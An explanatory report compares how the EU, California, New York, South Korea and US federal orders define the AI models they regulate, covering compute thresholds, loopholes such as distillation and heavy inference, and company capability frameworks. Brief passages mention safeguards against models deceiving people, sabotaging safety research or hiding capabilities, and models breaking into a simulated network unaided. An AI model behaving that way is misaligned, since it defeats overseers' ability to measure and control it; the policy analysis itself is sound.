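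*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The one-third rule for modified models

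Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. According to its *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning uses far less.

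A company whose changes to a model exceed the threshold has to document only those changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is legally presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission.

If the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. Most systemic-risk models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier usually faces a stricter limit if the original developer keeps the figure secret.

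The rule can also leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2.5 × 10^24. The modification used less than a third of the original compute, so the second company probably isn't a provider. But the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, though neither company crossed it alone. The Commission could still address this by finding that the change was significant or by designating the model as posing systemic risk.

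### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic. The computing used for the developer's later fine-tuning and other significant changes also counts toward the total.

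Under SB 53, a frontier model developer's duties also depend on its revenue. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each release and reporting serious safety incidents. The revenue test spares companies that can't afford a large compliance department, but it also spares a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells very little.

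Developers classify their own models under SB 53. California has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal procedure and cannot designate a smaller model, though its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The amended act applies from 1 January 2027 and exempts universities'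 academic research.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, so the government can change it without a vote in parliament. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds criteria on how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are. High compute alone is therefore not enough for a model to be covered, whereas in the EU it creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut.

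Two other parts of the act don't depend on compute. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label the output. "High-impact" AI, which covers uses such as medical care, hiring and lending, carries further duties. The act exempts AI for defence and national security.

### The federal government of the United States

The 10^26 figure comes from an order President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. These thresholds were to apply until the department set its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished a permanent rule, but California, New York and South Korea have since adopted the 10^26 threshold.

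In June 2026 Trump issued an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) points out that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

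The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check how officials select models. They can only see which models the government has acted on, and those were the newest from two leading companies. In practice, officials seem to be designating models by name more than applying a threshold.

On 29 September 2026 a further order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), the order did not change the legal definition. The main definition in federal statute, from 2020, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A spam filter can meet that definition, so an agency might now call its filter "Super Intelligence", but the new name would create no new legal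 duties.

The new name could still cause trouble in contracts. OpenAI and Microsoft once considered replacing "AGI" in their contract with "artificial superintelligence", a much harder threshold to reach. If a contract used "superintelligence" today without defining it, one side could argue that ordinary software qualified. A judge would probably reject that argument after looking at what the parties had intended, but they would have to go to court to find out.

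### The thresholds compared

| Regime | Property | Number | Who decides | Main exemptions | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | Competence at a wide range of tasks | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | Provider, then Commission | Research before release; some duties for open models | Commission revises its guidelines |
| EU, systemic risk | Capabilities of the most advanced models | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Commission | Models that rebut the presumption | Commission amends the threshold |
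| California | Foundation model and training compute | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the main duties | Developer, then attorney general and courts | Smaller companies, from the main duties | Legislature |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | Developer, then attorney general and courts | Academic research | Legislature |
| South Korea | Compute, state of the technology and risk | 10^26 FLOP | Science ministry | Defence and national security | Government decree |
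| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training compute | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Company, reporting to Commerce Department | None based on company size | Commerce Department |
| US framework of June 2026 | Leading models | Not public | Federal officials | Not public | Not public |

### One model under every regime

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a language model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company then sells access to a chatbot in all these places.

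In the EU, the model's training compute is 300 times the indicator for general-purpose models and three times the threshold for systemic risk. The company should notify the Commission before the main training run and must meet the heavier duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. Another company that fine-tuned the model would become a provider if it used more than 10^25 FLOP to do so, or more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it could neither learn nor estimate the model's original training compute.

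The same model used less than a third of the compute that California's law requires for a frontier model, so the law doesn't cover it, whatever the company's revenue. New York's act won't cover it either. The company could bring the model under both laws by training it further, but that would take another 7 × 10^25 operations, more than twice what it had already used.

South Korea's rules for the most powerful systems wouldn't apply either, though the company would have to label the chatbot's output. If a hospital used the model for diagnosis, its rules on high-impact AI could also apply.

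The 2023 order would not have required a report on this model. Nobody outside the government can tell from the model's compute whether the June 2026 framework would cover it. Federal agencies would call it Super Intelligence under the September order.

The EU thus presumes that the model is among the most advanced in the world, while California's law classes it as too small to be a frontier model. The EU's lower threshold is easier to defend because providers can contest the presumption. California has no such procedure for developers whose models exceed 10^26 operations, so a threshold that caught many ordinary models would do more harm there.

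### Twenty jurisdictions and 52 definitions

Few other places define the models they regulate as precisely. In their August 2026 survey of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills. They found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or something similar in 42 of these documents. The other 59 (58 percent) define no such class.

Only 5 of the 20 binding instruments in the survey define the class of AI they apply to, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. A missing definition matters less for a ban on conduct, such as distributing fake campaign videos, than for a duty to test models before release.

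Fewer than a third of the 52 definitions mention generality, in the sense of being able to perform a variety of tasks. The most common feature, found in 22 of them, is training on large amounts of unlabelled data. Eighteen define generative AI by what it produces, which can classify a model differently from the EU's test. For example, a model that only composes songs is generative AI, but the Commission's guidelines treat it as too narrow to be general-purpose.

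Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's definitions included all six features they looked for. They acknowledge that they drew those features partly from the AI Act, which favored the EU in the comparison.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

A compute threshold applies to a model, but people buy and use systems. The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". The distinction between models and systems is even less clear elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues classed half of the definitions they examined as covering models and only four as covering systems in the EU's sense. The rest are unclear about which they cover.

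By contrast, when Sun and colleagues searched regulations, standards and academic papers for definitions of AI in general, they found more definitions of AI systems and related terms (83) than of AI models and related terms (43). Most of the official definitions derive from documents by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and share their ambiguities.

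The boundary between a model and the service built on it can determine whether a remedy works. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. It lifted the ban after OpenAI gave users more information about how it handled data. The new notices changed the service but not the model's parameters, which the personal data may already have influenced.

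The facial recognition company Clearview AI used the boundary in its defence, arguing that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of faces that regulators objected to. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case doesn't show that the argument succeeded.

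AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the boundary between models and systems more important. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as systems under the AI Act, though not necessarily high-risk ones. If an agent runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider has the heavier duties.

An agent's performance depends on much more than that model. Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, and Claude lost money. A later trial in the company's offices went much better, with improved models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system gave away a games console and lost more than $1,000.

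A company that builds such an agent from someone else's model may greatly change what the model can be used to do. But connecting tools and adding a second agent use no training compute, so the one-third rule never makes the company the model's provider.

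## What does a training-compute threshold miss, and how can it be repaired?

Connecting a model to tools is one of several ways to make an AI system more capable without increasing the training compute that determines its legal status. Lawmakers still chose compute because the alternatives were harder to apply before a model's release.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Besides being predictable before training starts, compute is a single number that engineers can calculate from their records. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on two language models whose developers continued the training of existing ones, uses this formula:

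training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

One short trial ran on 8 chips for 900 seconds. Each chip could perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, and the developers assumed that it achieved 30% of that, which gives 4.86 × 10^18 FLOP. The assumed share matters a lot, because for the larger model's whole training, shares based on measurements gave a total about 2.2 times as high as a flat 30% would have.

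Outsiders have less information about a model's training compute. The research institute Epoch AI often has to infer it from benchmark scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, this method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own records.

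The third reason is that compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which a language model's error in predicting text falls at a steady rate as its training compute grows. In one version, the error is proportional to compute^(−0.15), so ten times the compute reduces it by about 29%. A run of 10^26 FLOP also costs around $100 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without a separate test of their size.

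The correlation with training compute is weaker across different kinds of models. ESM3, a protein model, took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate it anyway.

A training-compute threshold also becomes less reliable when developers change their methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around then, developers turned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The threshold covers reinforcement learning, which is a form of training, but not the computation a model uses while answering.

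In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four techniques that can produce a more capable model while keeping its counted compute below a legal threshold. They estimate how much compute each technique saves and propose a repair for each.

### Fine-tuning

Developers typically spend less than 1% of a model's original training cost on fine-tuning it. Tracking all fine-tuning would be impractical. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. But a developer could call a long second training run "fine-tuning", and the 2023 US order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations.

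Pistillo and Villalobos look for the point at which fine-tuning becomes retraining. In one set of scaling experiments, a model's error varied by about 1% by chance, so they require a 2% improvement before they treat it as real. Under the scaling law above, that takes 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). They round this up to 15% and recommend that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds that share of the original training compute, whether in one run or several.

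Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on initial training, and the legal threshold is 10^25. The result depends on the rule and on the amount of fine-tuning:

| Rule | 2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Each run counts separately | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| All training counts, as in the EU | 1.1 × 10^25, above | 1.02 × 10^25, above |
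| Fine-tuning counts only if it exceeds 15% | 22%, so it counts: above | 13%, so it doesn't: below |

Pistillo and Villalobos prefer the 15% rule to the EU's cumulative rule because the EU's also counts fine-tuning that makes a model safer. This drawback seems small, since such fine-tuning rarely adds much compute, and a cumulative rule avoids disputes over which training was for safety.

The 15% figure also measures average improvement in predicting text, while a regulator may care about one dangerous skill. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved results on particular tasks using between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. Neither rule would do much to detect such an improvement.

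### When a second company does the training

Adding up all the training compute works less well when a second company does the later training. Suppose it adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 3 × 10^25. The total is 3.9 × 10^25, almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the original developer had done this work, its existing duties would cover the improved model. But the second company used only 30% as much compute as the original training, so under the European Commission's one-third rule it probably isn't a provider and doesn't have a provider's duties.

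If the first company had kept its figure secret and the second could not estimate it, the same work would have made the second company a provider under the Commission's fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A proportional limit also grows with the model. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Another company could add 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to a model of that size without reaching a third of its original training compute. The added compute alone would be sixteen times the EU's threshold and more than California requires for a frontier model. The Commission could still find the change significant, since it assesses modifications case by case (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

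A fixed limit on later training would avoid both problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. One would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, separately, using more than 10^23 FLOP to train a finished model further. An inspector could apply the second limit without knowing anything about the original run. The EU could use a similar limit alongside its one-third rule, but the figure would need to be much higher because the EU regulates large models instead of banning them.

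*Thomson* counts 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its larger model and concludes that the model is far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Two stages of the developers' own later training account for 85% of that total, so it can't include much of the compute used to train the original model. But under the one-third rule, as it stands in 2026, the developers' status depends on the original model. If that model's compute were unknown, a fallback limit would apply. The limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if the original model had no systemic risk, and the developers would have used fourteen times that amount. If it did have systemic risk, they would have used only about a seventh of the limit.

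### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the "student", on the outputs of another model, the "teacher". The student is usually smaller. Because it learns from the teacher's answers, it needs less training than a model trained on ordinary text.

A developer could use distillation to avoid a threshold by training a teacher model above it, keeping the teacher private, and selling a student model that falls below it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and two related techniques can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to a factor of ten.

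The evidence that distillation cuts training compute by a factor of ten is uneven. Orca, a model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, Llama 2 7B. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but this compares size, not compute, and a small student may also be less capable. In the experiment that compares performance directly, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. The other evidence for a factor of ten comes from agents trained by trial and error, one of which learned from teachers and matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps.

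The EU already counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, but this captures only a small part of what a student model gains from its teacher. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter. Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters, took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and generates a trillion tokens for the student. That adds about 10^24 FLOP to the student's total, a thirtieth of the compute used to train the teacher.

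Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two repairs for distillation. A law could cover every student model whose teacher model was above the threshold, regardless of the compute used to train the student. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 FLOP in the United States.

The first repair would cover the private teacher, but it would also cover many small developers. A team of six, like the one that made Orca, would face the same duties as a leading laboratory because it had used that laboratory's chatbot, and it might not know how much compute was used to train the chatbot's model. Applying the rule only where the same company controls both teacher and student would exempt these teams and still cover the private teacher.

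The second repair seemed manageable when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, because fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP. But the lower threshold would still miss some serious work, such as the larger model in *Thomson*, which used less than half that much compute. It would miss that model even if the law treated continued training as a form of reuse.

### Growing a small model into a large one

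A developer can also train a small model, add parameters to it, and continue training the larger model (model expansion). The larger model improves faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained.

Savings in published experiments range from about 20% to 76%. One method saved 22.5% on GPT-2 Medium and 44.7% on BERT-Base, two early language models. The 76% figure comes from an image model, and the method behind it saved at most about 60% on language models. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier models.

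With a 50% saving in compute, a developer could use 6 × 10^24 FLOP to make a model as capable as one that would otherwise take 1.2 × 10^25. The EU counts both stages of training, but the total would still be below its threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose lower thresholds for expanded models: 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 if lawmakers want to account for the largest savings.

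This repair is harder to justify than the others. Better data and better training software also let developers do more with the same compute, and nobody proposes a separate threshold for each. If the law singled out expansion, a developer could choose another efficient method that the law didn't name. Lawmakers would do better to lower the general threshold as training becomes more efficient.

### More computation for each answer

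Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. A developer can improve the answers without increasing the compute used in training, either by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many attempts and selecting the best.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. Gains usually level off after that, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. The evidence comes from experiments with repeated attempts. On a mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. On a programming benchmark, 1,000 times as much inference compute helped more than 100 times the training compute did.

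One proposed repair is to convert extra inference compute into equivalent training compute and add it to the training total. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If the developer raised that to 10^14, a thousandfold increase, the law would treat the model as though its training had taken 10^26 FLOP. (The original example uses 10^15 and calls that a thousandfold increase, but it is ten-thousandfold.) The conversion rate is illustrative, and the actual rate varies between tasks.

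In 2025 they thought developers might be discouraged from relying on inference because it makes every request more expensive. That deterrent has since weakened. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while overall computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much the software around a trained model can affect its performance.

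Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging non-statutory code ties any duty to inference. The thresholds in California, New York and South Korea also count only training compute. Providers of systemic-risk models in the EU have duties after release, such as reporting serious incidents, but heavy inference doesn't trigger them.

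A legal threshold for inference compute would be difficult to write because the amount used varies with each request. A developer can state the longest reasoning time it offers, but a customer can send the same question a thousand times and keep the best answer. If the model is openly available, the developer may never know this happened. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does.

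Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and someone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in controls. The European Commission has a partial answer, since it can consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether to designate it, but it describes its thinking on AI agents as preliminary.

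### What California's vetoed bill did about derivatives

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have addressed some of these gaps by covering certain fine-tuned versions of a model as well as the original. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

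Under SB 1047, lesser changes produced a "covered model derivative". The category included lightly fine-tuned copies, copies with other changes made after training, and copies combined with other software, and it also covered exact copies. Copies combined with other software could have included an AI agent built on a covered model, which the EU's one-third rule does not cover. Unlike the EU's limit, SB 1047's limit on fine-tuning was a fixed amount, so it would not have grown with the original model.

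All this applied only if the original model was covered. If a developer had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, the total would have been 1.1 × 10^26. But Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the fine-tuning would apparently not have counted, because the model began below the threshold. California's current law, SB 53, closes this gap by including the developer's later fine-tuning in the total.

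An earlier draft of SB 1047, from May 2024, also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". This would have covered many distilled and expanded models without naming the techniques.

The clause would also have been hard to apply, because a developer would have had to predict its model's scores before training it and compare them with those of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had passed that threshold by the end of 2024. Fixing the comparison in 2024 would also have brought more small developers under the clause over time, because models that perform as well as that year's best get cheaper to train every year. The legislature dropped the clause and passed a bill that relied on compute and cost. In his veto message,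 Newsom questioned whether either was a better basis for regulation than the system's actual risks.

### How many models are above the line?

Fixed thresholds also cover more models as developers build larger ones. In 2025, forecasters extrapolating from past trends estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median estimate of 165. Pistillo and Villalobos had counted about 20 at the end of 2024.

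No complete count exists for late 2026. Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it can't rule out, but its list ends in mid-2025 and doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately. Bertuzzi expected tens more in 2026, so the true number is probably well above 33, and a total of 165 by 2028 looks plausible.

The higher American threshold will have the same problem later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80 depending on investment. It projected over 200 by 2030.

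*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that some experts have recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The Act contains no formula for changing the figure. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but it would also widen the gaps described above, because distillation and heavier inference give smaller models more of the abilities that once required a large training run.

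A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. In the same 2025 forecast, a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models in the median case, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But a developer could not be sure whether the rule covered its model without knowing its rivals' compute, and a dangerous model would no longer be covered once someone trained another with more than ten times the compute.

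### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds treat them as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. Pistillo and Villalobos regard a threshold as an inexpensive way to choose which models to examine more closely, with tests and reports to follow. Ansari likewise calls thresholds a useful pre-screen that is necessary but not sufficient. On this view, wrongly including a harmless model leads to some paperwork and testing, and a later stage can correct the mistake.

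Missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, because no later stage will examine the missed model unless somebody has the power to add it. The EU's law lets the Commission add a dangerous model or remove a harmless one, while California's law allows neither. The EU's law is therefore more consistent with defending the threshold as a first filter.

A model's reach could serve as a second indicator and catch some of what compute misses. The European Commission's research centre published six studies in October 2025, and one topic was reach as a criterion for systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). A group of Chinese scholars had proposed a similar criterion in a 2024 draft law, which based its categories on compute, number of parameters or scale of use. Before releasing a model, a developer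 can't know how many users it will have, so reach could supplement a compute threshold but not replace it.

Existing laws also rely on developers to report their own compute, so none of these repairs would help with a training run that a developer hid or spread across several sites.

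## What happens when the legal trigger is a measured capability?

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, so a rule could instead set its threshold at a capability and require a test for it. The best-known capability thresholds are in the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves. California now requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks, so whether a company has broken the law can depend on how it rates its own model.

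### How the companies set their thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it could, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI tests the model, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, and the company's leadership decides. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

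GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced functions (Fortune, 2026). In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold and was acting as a precaution.

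In May 2025, Anthropic had similarly applied stricter protections, known as ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. One threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy is whether a model could significantly help a person with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. The company's chief executive and a designated officer make these decisions.

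Anthropic also watches for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on an index that combines many benchmarks, explains that the company checks whether scores on the index start to rise faster from one model to the next, which may mean that AI is accelerating its own development. The scores did start to rise faster, but Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers. Two people could therefore accept the same measurements and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. According to the notes, most benchmarks had also become too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model of early 2026, and a different selection of benchmarks could change its score.

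Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for similar dangers, and its September 2025 version added harmful manipulation. The company designs its tests to give a warning before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company's governance bodies must review a safety case (a documented argument that the risks are acceptable) before the company releases the model.

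### How a rating becomes a legal fact

California's SB 53 legally requires major developers to do what their own frameworks promise. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance, as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The law doesn't define "High" or specify which capabilities a developer must measure. But if OpenAI's framework requires a safeguard for High models and OpenAI rates a model High, releasing the model without that safeguard can break the law.

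The developer can change the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. All three companies have also signed an EU code of practice that calls for them to define risk levels by what a model can do.

In California, a capability rating has this legal force only if the model also exceeds the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Many leading models may fall below it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. These included models that advanced the state of the art. California counts later fine-tuning toward the total, so some might still exceed the threshold. Anthropic could give any of the others its most serious rating,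 and SB 53 would not require it to apply the matching safeguards.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In November 2025, OpenAI rated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. When it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High three months later, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop a model with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

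OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" came from the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report clarified its intent. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

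Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. Nolan reports that OpenAI had no definitive test for this and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI could not prove that the model had High cyber capability, but assumed that it did. It concluded that the model lacked autonomy, even though it could not measure that definitively either. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, the model would have needed the extra safeguards on either reading of the framework.

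California's attorney general would not say whether the office was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by adding the words "in conjunction with" to its framework a month earlier.

A similar dispute followed over the Critical threshold. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin thought a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. If it had, the framework required OpenAI to have safeguards in place before continuing development. Johnston also thought the model met the criteria on a plain reading. By December, OpenAI had rated two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical.

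### Rewriting the framework

Companies have also revised their frameworks as the thresholds began to matter. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, on which it had rated several models "medium", one level below "high". It said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

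On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to systems that handle the model's weights.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Its stated reasons were that testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that pausing alone would achieve little if competitors continued. One threshold was whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Earlier that month, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests for this threshold that they could no longer rule out that the model could do this work.

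These reasons are plausible, and tests that are never revised soon become obsolete. But each change either removed a threshold or made crossing one less demanding. OpenAI has since added requirements as well. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a new review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

### What the test conditions change

A threshold based on a test score also has to specify the test software. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with adapted software and 70.3% with the standard version. OpenAI would want the adapted software if a score of 90% triggered a payment to the company, but the standard software if that score barred it from releasing the model. Weak testing can understate a capability, so a low score is poorer evidence about a model than a high one.

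An outside tester with no stake in the result can help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

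The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, which is appropriate for measuring what a model can do but not what a customer could do with it. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the task was easier than attacking a guarded company from outside. The institute still thought the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating. Its opinion is credible because it disclosed the test conditions, but SB 53 gives it no power to change a rating.

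### A limit on perplexity

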